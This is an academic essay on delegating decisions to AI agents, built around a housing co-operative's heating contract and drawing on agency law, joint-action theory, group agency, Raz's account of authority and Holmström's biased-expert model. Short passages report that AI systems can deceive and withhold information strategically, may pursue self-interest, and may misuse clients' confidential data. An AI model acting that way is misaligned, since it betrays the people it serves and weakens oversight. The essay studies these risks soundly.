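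The agent translates the mandate into intentions to pursue, a policy on what it may do, and a profile of what matters and how much. "Take care of my travel" might become a commitment to monitor and book trips, a spending cap, and a heavy weight on punctuality. At each step the agent picks the most valuable course the policy permits, even if a forbidden one would be more valuable. If two courses would both achieve the goal, it does not favour the one that changes more and leaves a greater burden behind. Delegation can fail as early as the translation, because what the agent takes on may differ from what the principal meant. The account is theoretical and includes no experiments, so it describes how a representative ought to behave but does not show that any existing system behaves that way.

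### How far a mandate can reach

These theories suggest that members can delegate as much to a representative as they can specify in a mandate, provided that the people the representative deals with can recognise it as authorised.

A mandate can be clear without spelling out every choice. A power of attorney over someone's investments may leave every purchase to the proxy and still be clear, since anyone can tell whether she has bought an investment or something else. An instruction to "sort out the heating" is much less clear, because it might or might not cover replacing the boiler. Prices, dates and types of transaction make good boundaries. The members would do better to offer "fair terms" as guidance on how to use discretion within those boundaries than to make it a boundary itself.

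Recognition depends on what the supplier can find out. Journalists see a spokesperson at a lectern with the company's name on it, but an email from an AI agent looks the same whether the agent may sign for up to 60,000 euros or for nothing. The co-operative could tell suppliers in writing what the agent may sign, or keep a register for them to check. It would then be fairer to apply Hobbes's rule that people deal with an actor at their own risk, since the supplier could have protected itself. If the supplier also uses an AI agent, the two systems might exchange their limits almost instantly, but people on both sides would still have to accept in advance that such an exchange counts.

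This view is more permissive than the instrument view in that the manager does not need to foresee everything the system might do, as long as its worst actions would fall outside the mandate and suppliers could tell that they did. But it is stricter in that he may not use the system to sign at all unless the members have given him the power to appoint it, however well he understands it and however willing he is to pay for its mistakes.

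### Can a system accept a role?

Both philosophers require a proxy to have intentions and accept its role, and it is doubtful that an AI agent does either. Ludwig recognises that people hold some roles without accepting them. For example, captors assign prisoners of war a role with rules attached and enforce the rules by threats. But he sets such cases aside, and the proxies in his theory all accept their roles. Garcia-Godinez says explicitly that nobody can impose the role of proxy, that both parties must be capable of intentional action, and that a dog cannot be its owner's proxy because the owner cannot authorise it to do anything. His example involving AI is an IT company that installs a system which breaks data-protection rules, and the proxy in that example is the company.

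It might be enough for the intentions to be functional. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines an intention as a commitment with a target, a priority, a condition for keeping it in force, a condition for ending it, and a set of permitted behaviours. A system that takes up, ranks and drops goals in this way has intentions in that sense, whether or not it experiences anything. Garcia-Godinez could not easily object that a machine has no inner life, because he accepts law firms as proxies and a firm has no inner life of its own either. He considers a company an agent because of its internal structure and its autonomous way of making decisions. An AI agent arguably has both, although a defender of his view could answer that a firm's intentions depend on those of the people in it.

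Acceptance is harder to find in an automated system. A law firm accepts a case through its partners, who know that they are taking on an obligation and could have declined. For Garcia-Godinez, that obligation is the proxy's reason for acting. Developers can train a system to show a possible functional equivalent of acceptance, such as registering its mandate, declining tasks outside it and changing its behaviour when the mandate changes, without the system ever taking on an obligation. If the manager configures an agent and it neglects the job, he has grounds to replace it, but it has not broken a commitment. The appeal to functional intentions therefore goes some way towards meeting the first requirement but does not meet the second.

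Another reply is that the system is not a proxy in the full sense, but the law should create a status that works like one. Ludwig's own theory leaves room for this, since objects can have status functions too. A letter bearing a royal seal, for example, can count as the king's even though the seal has not accepted any role. An AI agent's signature could similarly commit the co-operative within published limits, if the members, the suppliers and the courts all treated it that way. The comparison is imperfect because a seal does not compose the letter. Still, institutions already let a court-appointed guardian act in another person's name without that person's authorisation, and they could similarly let an AI agent act for the co-operative without having accepted the role.

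Legislators would have to decide how much of agency law to attach to such a status. The Restatement excludes programs because they lack legal capacity, so a statute conferring that capacity would end that exclusion. Kolt cites a more modest approach from the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that courts can impose liability for what AI agents do by ascribing intentions to agents that have none, or by applying objective standards. Neither step would give an AI agent money of its own. If it signed a 75,000-euro contract that the co-operative could disown, the supplier would bear the loss unless the law made someone else liable.

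### When the instructions run out

Even a fully qualified representative sometimes has to act without knowing what the principal wants. Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, calls this the proxy epistemic gap. She discusses future avatars that would learn from a person's conversations and decisions, then attend meetings or work online in that person's place. An agent that buys heat has the same problem.

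In one of Sweeney's examples, someone tells a proxy whom to vote for in a council election. Just before the vote, the candidate withdraws or turns out to be a fraud. The proxy could abstain, choose someone else or vote as instructed, and the instructions do not settle which. In another example, a medical proxy knows that a patient was willing to donate organs and must decide whether to leave the whole body to science. That willingness is a reason to agree, but the patient also wanted a traditional funeral. The proxy can ask relatives, but must then decide whose testimony to believe and whether recent remarks outweigh older ones. People settle such questions by common sense, which she thinks may be difficult to replicate in an artificial system.

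She argues that fuller instructions would not close the gap, because situations differ in too many small ways to cover in advance. Telling the proxy to do nothing when in doubt would not close it either, because doubtful cases are so common that the proxy would be of little use, and doing nothing can also cause harm. For example, an agent that declines to renew a contract in October because the supplier has changed its name may leave 40 households without heating.

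The limits of the mandate do not solve this problem, because it arises even when the agent stays within them. Sweeney describes John, who attends a council meeting to vote as Bill's proxy and picks a fight there. Bill is responsible for the vote and John for the fight. But suppose that the AI agent uses its authority to choose a supplier and signs a contract for 58,000 euros with one whose treatment of customers in debt appals the members. The co-operative is the author of the contract by Garcia-Godinez's test, and Sweeney would hold it responsible for a choice that none of its members would have made. The members could have excluded that supplier by name if they had thought of it, but they could not have excluded every supplier that they might later object to.

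The gap may be narrower for most AI agents than for Sweeney's proxies, who often stand in for people who are absent or unable to decide, because the manager can usually be reached by phone. Kolt discusses training "humble" AI agents, which are uncertain about their principals' goals and so more likely to ask. But each question takes some of the time that delegation was supposed to save. Asking also works only if the agent notices the gap, and an agent that confidently infers the members' wishes from last year's emails will not ask.

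Sweeney adds that a proxy relationship lasts only while others see it as one. If John goes to the council in Bill's place for long enough, the councillors may start to deal with him as John, and it becomes less reasonable to hold Bill responsible for what John does there. Something similar could happen if a supplier bargains with the same AI agent for years and stops asking what the members have authorised.

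### Where agency law fits badly

Agency law developed around human beings, and some of its methods depend on people caring about penalties and rewards. Desai and Riedl's point that software does not fear penalties applies equally to rewards, such as a share of the profits. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say that robots "don't necessarily care about money". Engineers could perhaps build an agent that did care about its own resources, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

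Kolt believes that incentives often address the wrong problem. When a human agent causes harm, the reason is often disloyalty, whereas with an AI agent it is often incompetence, as when a customer-service agent meets an unfamiliar question and misstates the company's policy. When Kolt was writing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest was limited but growing, so this contrast may weaken as systems change.

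Disloyalty can also come from the company behind the agent. An AI agent with no selfish aims may still use a client's confidential information to produce targeted marketing or train new models. A human agent who used such information for his own or a third party's purposes would breach his duty. Kolt suggests a presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions served the user. That would help only if the explanations were accurate, and he notes that AI systems can deceive people and withhold information strategically. The duty to inform is also hard to apply to AI agents, because it requires human agents to disclose material facts they know or should know, and researchers are still working out how to tell what an AI system "knows".

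These differences matter less for limits that others can enforce, such as a cap on payments at the bank, than for loyalty and candour, which have no such outside check. The members therefore have more reason to let the agent choose among suppliers under the cap than to let it decide what to tell those suppliers about households that are behind with their bills.

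## The view that people and systems act as a group

On a third view, the members, the manager and the AI agent made the contract as a group, and none of them was the sole actor. The members set the limits, the manager chose and started the system, and the AI agent found a supplier and signed. Garcia-Godinez denied that a seller and her estate agent form a group in the way two footballers do. Anyone who takes the third view has to explain why the co-operative and its AI agent are more like the footballers.

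Philosophers have two accounts of what such a group could be. In the first, people act together when each intends to do something with the others, as when friends paint a house. In the second, the group is itself an agent, an organised body such as a company or a court that forms its own judgements and acts on them. Both accounts concern what makes several people a group, whereas Bandura's collective efficacy concerned how confident groups are. An AI agent could have a place in an organisation even if it did not qualify as someone's partner in acting together.

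### Interlocking plans and joint commitments

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, builds acting together out of the plans of individuals. People's plans are usually partial. Someone who means to visit her sister in Boston next month buys the air ticket now and leaves the journey from the airport for later. The plan rules out a ticket to Paris for the same day, and it would be irrational of her never to fill in the missing steps. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if they meet five conditions:

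1. Each intends that the two of them travel there together.
2. Each intends that this happen partly by way of the other's intention, so their intentions interlock. Someone who plans to throw the other into the boot of the car fails this condition.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other on the way.
4. Each intention will persist, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does.
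5. All this is largely out in the open between them.

The fourth condition also explains how anyone can intend something that depends on another person. If my keeping to the plan leads you to keep to it too, I can be fairly sure that we will travel as long as I still intend it.

Bratman's conditions for shared activity do not include obligation. He imagines a string quartet whose players have all been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they owe one another nothing. They can still play together, because each of them fits her part to the others'. Promises and moral duties often support shared activity, but he thinks philosophers have to argue for them separately.

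The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks this leaves out something essential. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) describes José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta is in a position to demand that he go on, but a bystander is not. If he announces that he is going home, she may well feel that he should have got her agreement first. Yet neither of them need personally want to reach the bank. Marta may be planning to start a quarrel halfway there, and José may be planning to complain about his knee.

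Gilbert explains all of this by joint commitment. In the basic case, people become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to be and all of them know this. They are then committed to endorse a goal "as a body", which means that their combined words and actions should resemble those of a single person who has that goal. They act together if and only if each acts in light of such a commitment to promote the goal. Because they made the commitment together, each has the standing to hold the others to it, and none can cancel it alone unless they have an understanding that allows this. The obligations this creates are not moral, so people who have set out to do something wrong together still owe each other their parts in it, in Gilbert's sense, although they ought to stop.

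The disagreement about obligation matters for machines. An AI agent goes some way towards meeting Bratman's conditions, if we identify intentions by their function. It can make a partial plan for approaching suppliers, fill in the steps, and adjust its bargaining when the manager changes his mind about the length of the contract. The fourth condition is the hardest for it to meet. If the manager calls off the search, the agent stops, but if the agent breaks down, the manager finds another agent or writes to the suppliers himself. Bratman mentions "special asymmetric cases" in which one person can control how another acts, and the manager's position looks more like that. Still, Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, so an AI agent that fails one of them might qualify another way.

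Gilbert's conditions are also necessary, so her account excludes the AI agent more clearly. The agent can produce the sentence "I am ready to work on this with you", but the manager may close the program whenever he likes, and hardly anyone would think he owed it an explanation. One could reply that their understanding allows him to leave. In a similar case of Gilbert's, Patty and Fred start talking on Fifth Avenue and walk together for as long as it suits them both. But Patty and Fred are both free to stop, and each could complain if the other broke some other part of the understanding.

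The system fits better into Gilbert's theory, in which people can commit themselves in advance to whatever a particular process produces, such as one member's decisions. The 40 households might similarly commit themselves to accept any supplier that the AI agent picks within their limits. They would then be acting together through a system that is not a member of the group.

### How a board can decide what most of it rejects

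Peter French, an American philosopher, argued from 1979 that a company can act intentionally because it has what he called a corporate internal decision structure. Part of this structure is a chart of who holds which position and who answers to whom. The company also has policies, and when an employee carries one out, French thought the company acted for reasons of its own. He concluded that companies are full moral persons. In the co-operative, the rules might require a majority of the three-person board to decide on major repairs at a minuted meeting. If the three members agreed on a repair while talking on the stairs, it would become the co-operative's decision only once a majority voted for it at such a meeting.

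Christian List and Philip Pettit examined in more detail how a group turns its members' judgements into its own. A majority vote on each question, the obvious method, can produce inconsistent group judgements even when every member is consistent. Suppose the board has to decide whether the old boiler is unsafe and whether the co-operative has the money to replace it. All three members agree that the co-operative should replace the boiler now if both are true, and not otherwise.

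| | The old boiler is unsafe | The money is there | Replace it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treasurer | Yes | No | No |
| Secretary | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority believes that the boiler is unsafe and a majority believes that the money is there, yet a majority rejects buying a new boiler, which everyone agrees follows from these two beliefs. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. None of the three members has contradicted herself, but the board cannot leave the inconsistency unresolved, because it has to write to the residents, answer the insurer and leave minutes for its successors to rely on. A letter saying that the boiler is dangerous, that the co-operative can afford a new one and that it will not buy one would be hard to defend at the next general meeting.

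The board could resolve this by voting only on the conclusion. It would then keep the boiler but have no agreed reason for doing so. Alternatively, it could vote on the two premises and accept what follows, in which case it would replace the boiler although two of its three members think it should not. If there were a third premise, such as whether an installer is free before winter, and each member doubted a different premise, every premise would pass by two votes to one and the board would reach a conclusion that all three members reject.

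List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, draws a more general lesson from formal results of this kind. A group's judgements can depend entirely on its members' judgements, yet its judgement on a given question need not depend only on their judgements on that question. Suppose the board's treasurer and secretary had each rejected both premises. The vote on replacing the boiler would still have been one to two, with the same people on each side, but a board that votes on premises would now have kept the boiler. Someone who knew only each member's view on replacing the boiler therefore could not tell what the board would decide.

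List gives one reason to regard group agents as real. If social scientists cannot explain what an organisation does without attributing aims and beliefs to it, he argues, they have provisional grounds for thinking that it has them, much as physicists have for believing in electromagnetic fields. Economists, for example, model firms as rational actors, and students of the Cold War model the superpowers as players in a game. Pedestrians in a street are not a group agent, and neither are workers on strike, because they still act as individuals, however well they co-ordinate. List therefore holds that group agents often rely on people acting together, but that acting together is not enough to create a group agent.

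The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez rejected this view. In *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*, Velasquez (1983) held that responsibility for a deliberate act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out by moving a body under their own direct control. Companies have no bodies, so other people must carry out their acts. He thought that blaming the company itself meant adopting "a dangerous organicism", which treats people as organs of a larger creature. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) added that a core argument for a separate corporate agent rests on an elementary mistake about wholes and parts. A queue may be long although nobody in it is long, for example, but this does not make the queue an extra being. He also argued that those who say organisations act intentionally have misunderstood "as-if" intentionality,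 the kind people express when they say that a plant wants light without supposing that it wants anything.

Velasquez can describe everything that happened at the board meeting. Three people voted, the secretary typed an order for a boiler she did not want, and the chair signed it. But an insurer who wanted to predict whether the order would go out would need to know how the board combines its votes. Asking each member whether to replace the boiler would give him the wrong answer. List's argument is therefore convincing about explanation, but it does not show that the board itself, over and above its members, deserves blame, which was Velasquez's main concern. When an AI agent signs, no person does the signing, and Velasquez would presumably hold the manager who started the agent responsible, as supporters of the instrument view do.

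### From companies to machines

Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, applies the idea of acting together to automated cars and military robots. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), he classifies agents by what they can do. The simplest pursue a goal in a limited domain by tracking their surroundings. More advanced agents also follow rules, and some do so under an authority that can stop them or take over. Responsible agents can also understand criticism and respond by defending or changing their actions. Nyholm thinks an automated car can have all of these abilities except those that only responsible agents have.

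Nyholm then asks who started the activity. A child who plays with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, the two are acting together, even though she does most of the work. An automated car does not decide to go to the grocer's, and its user or makers supervise it, so he describes the drive as a collaboration in which humans are in charge. The manager and his AI agent fit this description well.

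Nyholm's conditions are much easier to meet than Bratman's or Gilbert's. A robot vacuum cleaner pursues a goal, stays out of the rooms its owner has marked off and stops when he presses a button, yet it would be odd to say that it and its owner clean the flat together. The child with the rake, unlike the vacuum cleaner, can understand that she and her parent are doing the garden. One could accept everything Nyholm says about what cars can do and still conclude that people use them as instruments. His account is more persuasive as a description of who is in charge of what than as an argument that people and cars act together.

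List starts from group agents instead. He defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and a capacity to act on both. Organised groups and AI systems can meet these conditions, and he suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social rather than electronic.

This parallel does not by itself make an AI system part of any group. If List is right, an AI agent resembles the co-operative in that both are non-human agents, but two companies can resemble each other without forming a third. He also acknowledges that group agents are made up of people, whereas people typically only design and deploy AI systems. If anything, the parallel supports treating the system as a separate agent. A mixed group agent would need some further connection, such as a procedure that runs partly on people and partly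 on software. List allows for this when he predicts that new technologies may blur the boundaries between kinds of hardware. At the Institute for Ethics in AI's Oxford workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), David Storrs-Fox spoke on whether a mixed human-AI group agent can be blameworthy.

Work on "co-agency" from 2026 concentrates on that connection. *Behind the Paper*, an essay introducing the article *From Assistants to Agents*, argues that action is distributed over people, AI systems and the institutions that organise delegation, and that AI is neither a mere tool nor an independent actor. The article proposes examining such arrangements along four dimensions: initiative, decision scope, oversight and the attribution of responsibility. For the co-operative, these would cover whether the agent may open negotiations unasked, which terms it may settle, who reviews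 them, and who answers to the members. The board could settle all four points without deciding whether the AI agent belongs to the group. A follow-up, *From Fear to Framework*, says the practical aim is to make delegation more legible and oversight more meaningful.

### Member, part of the procedure, or neither

French's account most obviously has room for a machine. The co-operative could amend its rules so that a contract counts as its own if the AI agent has compared at least three offers and the price is within the limit. The agent would then occupy a position in the decision structure. French intended such positions for people, but a rule about what counts as a decision can refer to a program's output as easily as to a show of hands.

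On List and Pettit's account, an AI system could have more than one role in a group. Suppose that the board lets a system that monitors the boiler cast the secretary's vote on whether it is unsafe. The system's judgement would then count as a member's does. The system could also combine the members' judgements, by polling the three board members by email on the two premises, working out what follows and ordering the boiler. It would cast no vote in that role, but the result could depend on which questions it asked. The same three opinions lead to a new boiler if it asks about the premises, and to no boiler if it asks about the conclusion. Whoever configures the questions therefore has more influence over the result than any single member of the board.

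Membership usually involves more than supplying a judgement. Members of a co-operative can propose changes to the voting rule, stand for the board and resign, and they live with the temperature that results. List thinks members are responsible for what a group does only if they have carried out its decisions knowingly and willingly, authorised them, or designed the organisation. A current AI agent can carry out a decision, but it is doubtful that it does so knowingly and willingly in the sense List requires, and it seldom has any say over how the organisation works. For now, it makes more sense to treat such a system as part of the decision procedure, like a voting rule or a standing order. An AI agent that the manager uses on his own laptop to polish his emails is neither a member nor part of the procedure.

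### What the procedure can absorb, contest and reverse

If an AI system is part of a group's procedure, how much the group can safely delegate to it depends on the rest of that procedure. The members can delegate as much as they can absorb, contest and reverse. This limit differs from those under the other views, because an AI agent might be predictable enough for the instrument view and keep to a clear mandate, and still overwhelm a board of three volunteers.

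Absorbing a system's work means understanding and judging it. A board that meets once a month can compare perhaps five offers. If the agent sends 200, the board will approve whichever one the agent ranks first. The members would then have delegated the choice of supplier without voting to do so. They could instead ask for the best five and the reason for leaving out the rest, or openly decide to delegate the choice.

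To contest a decision, a member needs someone who will listen, can give reasons and has the power to change it. List uses Pettit's word "conversable" for agents with whom people can argue in this way, and says that compliance departments and ethics committees can help make companies conversable. He does not claim that any AI system is truly conversable, but he holds that what matters for an organisation is whether people can argue with it as a whole, however it achieves this. The co-operative could therefore use a system that cannot defend its choices, provided that a board member can review them and overrule the system before the contract takes effect. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, similarly wants systems to log what they do, so that a person can explain it and, if necessary, apologise. He compares a good AI component to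 a prosthetic limb, which is valuable because it restores a person's agency, not because it can move on its own.

Decisions also differ in how easily the members can undo them. If the agent sets the radiators too low on Monday, someone can turn them up on Tuesday. Leaving a three-year contract may incur a penalty, so the board should see the contract before anyone signs it. The agent therefore has wide latitude over small daily adjustments and little over rare commitments, even if it is equally good at both.

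A human step in a procedure is useless if nobody can carry it out in time. Parks discusses the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the US investigators he cites, the software identified her six seconds before impact and reclassified her several times. By design, it suppressed emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened, and the driver was not paying adequate attention. The software monitored the road and a human was there to take over, so the arrangement looked like a team, but it depended on that person recognizing the danger and acting within seconds, and nobody could reverse the result.

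List proposes a stricter test for high-stakes settings. He says regulators should allow autonomous AI there only if its legal representatives take on full responsibility or the system is itself fit to be held responsible, which requires it to make moral judgements and act on them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. One such way is for a group to contest and reverse what the system does. This would help the co-operative more than the pedestrian in Tempe, because the co-operative's decisions leave time to object.

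The rule has its own drawbacks. A board that reviews every contract loses some of the speed it wanted from the system. It may also satisfy the rule only on paper, with an appeals procedure that no member knows about. Because the limit depends on the group, the same AI agent might warrant wide latitude in a well-run co-operative and hardly any in a poorly run one.

### Who commands and who can leave

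Critics can object that "team" is a flattering word for an arrangement in which one party gives the orders. People on a team normally have some say in what it does and can usually quit. The AI agent has no say and cannot quit, and some of the people who work with it may have little say or little freedom to quit.

The objection does not apply to Nyholm's own account, because he insists that the collaboration is hierarchical. He asks who can start, take over or stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works. These questions also bring in people whom a phrase like "the manager and his AI teammate" leaves out. In one of Nyholm's cases, a car's owner chooses the destination, while the company that built the car regularly updates it and so determines how it gets there. The company that supplies the co-operative's agent could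 likewise update it overnight and change how it bargains. The manager would still set the goals, but the supplier, which does not attend board meetings, would hold part of the command.

Nyholm does not extend his account to machines that people can no longer control or stop, which he says need a different analysis. The word "team" is most misleading in those cases because it suggests a working relationship that doesn't exist.

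The word "team" can also hide how its members experience working together. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action*, a paper on how the two kinds of collective action feel to the people taking part, points out that the word covers both a few friends playing football and an entire professional club. Friends who act together often feel that they can do more. People in a large organisation are more likely to feel that their actions are not their own, because the organisation's goals are hard for them to see or revise. The paper's example is Kira, a composite of several real cases, who runs diversity programmes at a university because she believes in them. She spends her days answering emails and pointing people to web pages, and feels powerless to turn ideas into action. Putting an AI agent between her and the decisions could make this worse. A caretaker who gets his repair list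 from a scheduling system every morning, and cannot find out why the leaking tap comes before the broken lock, is part of a team only in the way that someone working for a large professional club is.

Gilbert's theory is useful even if no machine can meet its conditions, because it connects being on a team with what the members may demand of each other. The caretaker might ask whether he can refuse a job, whether anyone has to explain the list to him, and whether the board needs his agreement before changing the arrangement. If the answer to all three is no, he is taking instructions and has good reason to want to know who they come from.

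Leaving is also harder for some parties than for others. The manager can close the program at any time, and the supplier can discontinue the agent. The households cannot easily leave a building in January, and if the agent holds the only usable record of three years of negotiations, the co-operative cannot easily stop using it. To be able to stop, the board would need its own copy of the contracts and correspondence, and at least one member who could take over the bargaining.

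## The view that decisions should go to whoever judges better

On a fourth view, a decision should go to whoever is likely to judge it best, whether that is the members, the manager or the system. The members could then ask who would choose the best supplier, without settling who acts when the AI agent signs. Patients reason this way when they let a doctor choose the anaesthetic. Philosophers have used the idea to explain when people should accept someone else's decisions, and economists have used it to calculate how much freedom to give an expert whose goals differ slightly from those of the person delegating.

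### Authority as a service

The best-known philosophical version of this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers that an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people it directs, a view he called the service conception.

In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) finds three clear conditions in this account. One is the normal justification thesis, which holds that a directive binds someone when following it will help her comply with the reasons she already has better than relying on her own judgement would. The members of the co-operative already have reasons to want a warm building, a low price and a contract they can get out of. The condition holds if accepting the AI agent's choice of supplier would serve these aims better than choosing for themselves.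 It might hold for the choice of supplier but not for boiler repairs, and for one household but not for a neighbour who trades energy for a living.

Under the dependence thesis, an authority must base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. An agent that ranked suppliers by the commission they paid its developer would fail this condition, even if its choices happened to suit the members.

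The independence condition excludes decisions that are more important to make for oneself than to make correctly. Raz thinks people partly create their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose. Being able to pick a better career for someone would not give a system the right to pick it. How many decisions the condition excludes is a separate and large question.

When all three conditions hold, a directive changes how a person should reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. On Raz's account, the limit gives a driver a reason to keep to 55 and a further reason not to act on her own arguments for going faster. If she weighed the limit against her own opinion on every stretch of road, she would often drive at the speed she would have chosen anyway and lose the benefit of having an authority. *Against Deference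 to Authority* argues that, by Raz's own standard, people would do better to form a habit of obedience than to treat their own reasons as excluded. The manager, for example, might habitually accept the agent's choices but still stop when one looked odd.

Consent matters much less here than on the view that the system is an authorised representative. According to Kirby, Raz allows consent to justify an authority that almost meets the conditions, but not one that falls well short. The members' vote therefore cannot make a poor judge legitimate and, more worryingly, a good judge might not need it. Critics have long complained that the service conception justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) answers one of them, Kenneth Himma, by arguing that Raz does limit an authority's jurisdiction, though "reluctantly and equivocally". Without such limits, a company whose software could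 run the building better than its residents could would have a claim to run it without their consent.

### Believing an expert and obeying an authority

In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, a set of slides on Raz and AI in government, Cyr (2019) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A forecaster who expects a cold January has theoretical authority. A manager may believe her and still decide not to buy more gas. A court that orders him to pay a bill has practical authority, and he has to pay even if he thinks the court is wrong.

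An AI system can fairly easily be an expert in this sense. It needs to be reliable on the subject, and the manager needs grounds for thinking so, but nobody has to give it a role or a status. Practical authority is harder to attribute to it because, for Raz, this includes a right to impose duties. The philosopher Stephen Darwall's rival account requires still more, since it ties authority to the standing that people have to make demands of one another. Star and Delmas discuss his account in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, but they prefer to start from a minimal conception, on which practical authority is authority over action and not belief. A machine could meet that definition more easily than Darwall's.

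The puzzle may not arise in most workplaces. The caretaker, for instance, must follow the scheduling system's repair list because the board has ordered it in advance, and the system only supplies the content of that order. Raz compared following an authority with taking advice and using technical devices, because in each case people use their own judgement to decide what to follow.

People may also defer without making that judgement. Karpova (2025), in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility*, describes systems whose outputs people follow because they seem accurate and efficient, although no institution has made them legitimate. One example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a discontinued program that recommended cancer treatments. She writes that doctors often deferred to it even when human judgement might have raised doubts. Raz would call this de facto authority, which does not by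 itself give a system the right to be obeyed.

### What a biased expert costs

In 1977 the Finnish economist Bengt Holmström analysed the question of deference mathematically. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes the dilemma he studied. A principal relies on a proxy who knows more than she does but has different preferences. To use his knowledge, she has to give him some discretion, which he can use to bias the decision in his own favour.

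Suppose the co-operative has to decide what share of next winter's gas to buy in advance at a fixed price. The best share, θ, depends on how prices will move, and the members consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The AI agent knows θ but always prefers a share larger than θ by a fixed amount b, its bias, perhaps because its developer trained it to put avoiding price rises above almost everything else. The members' loss is the squared distance between the share bought and θ, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

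If the members decide alone, their best choice is to buy half. Their average loss is then the average squared distance between 1/2 and θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If they let the agent buy whatever it likes, it always buys θ + b, and they always lose b². (The model allows the agent to buy more gas than the building needs, and it sometimes will.) With a bias of 0.2 they lose 0.040, less than half as much as when they decide alone. Full delegation is better than deciding alone when b² is below 1/12, or when the bias is below about 0.289.

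The members can do better by setting a cap. Holmström proved that, under these assumptions, the best mandate is an interval, which here means any share up to 1 − b. With a bias of 0.2, the cap is 0.8. When θ is 0.6 or less, the agent gets the share it wants and the members lose 0.040, as before. When θ is above 0.6, the agent wants more than 0.8 but must choose 0.8. The members would choose the same share if they knew only that θ was between 0.6 and 1, because 0.8 is the midpoint. Their average loss in those cases is 0.4²/12, or about 0.013. Since θ is at most 0.6 60% of the time, the overall loss is 0.6 × 0.040 + 0.4 × 0.013, or about 0.029. The general formula, for a bias of up to 1/2, is b² − 4b³/3.

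| Bias b | Members decide alone | Agent decides freely | Agent decides up to a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A limited mandate does best because it uses the agent's knowledge over most of the range and caps the choice where the agent's bias would push it too high. With a bias of 0.3 or 0.4, the members would do worse by handing over the decision completely than by keeping it, but they still gain by handing it over with a cap. As the bias grows, the cap falls and the gain shrinks. At 0.5, the cap is 1/2 and the agent never wants less than that, so it buys half every time and the members gain nothing by delegating.

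The agent's competence matters as well as its bias. If its estimates of θ are inaccurate, with errors that average zero and do not depend on θ, the average loss from full delegation is b² plus the average squared error. With a bias of 0.2 and a typical error of 0.25, that loss is about 0.103, so the members would do better to buy half without consulting the agent.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

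In Holmström's problem, the principal chooses what the proxy may do, and the proxy then does it. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Someone with formal authority may have little real authority. A principal who knows too little to judge a proposal will usually accept it if her interests are close enough to the proxy's. If the manager keeps the final signature but has read only one offer out of 40, he has the formal authority, but the agent that read them all has most of the real authority.

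Aghion and Tirole also saw an advantage in giving up formal authority. A proxy who expects to be overruled has little reason to investigate, so a principal who hands over the decision loses some control but gets a better-informed proxy. Ball and Gao work out how this affects the limits of a mandate when the proxy starts out ignorant and has to spend effort to learn θ. The best mandate may then have a gap in the middle, around the decision he would make if he learned nothing, as well as a cap at the top. The gap gives him more reason to learn. Under certain conditions on the effort learning takes, the principal even prefers a slightly biased proxy to an unbiased one. An unbiased proxy who learned nothing would make the same decision she would, so ruling it out hurts her as much as him, whereas ruling out a biased proxy's uninformed choice hurts her less.

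It is unclear how far this applies to AI agents. Software does not find research tedious, but the company running it pays for the computing and may have set it to search less than its users would like. If the agent would otherwise renew last year's contract without comparing alternatives, a rule against automatic renewal would work much like Ball and Gao's gap.

### Goals, constraints and the steps between

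In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) give another reason for discretion, which applies even if the system is no cleverer than its user. Solving a problem requires finding plans and intermediate goals, and a user may be unable to specify all of these in advance, especially when the situation is uncertain. She can instead supply the goal and the constraints and leave the means to the system. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination but could not list every turn of the wheel beforehand, and when the car has to avoid an accident there is no time to ask her.

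In Holmström's terms, the passenger does not know θ, the state of the world, and cannot find it out in time. The argument supports giving wide discretion over how to reach a goal when events move quickly. It is weaker when events move slowly, as with a heating contract that nobody has to sign before Friday, and it does not justify letting the taxi choose the destination. Chai and Railton note that the people who operate current systems still set most of those systems' goals.

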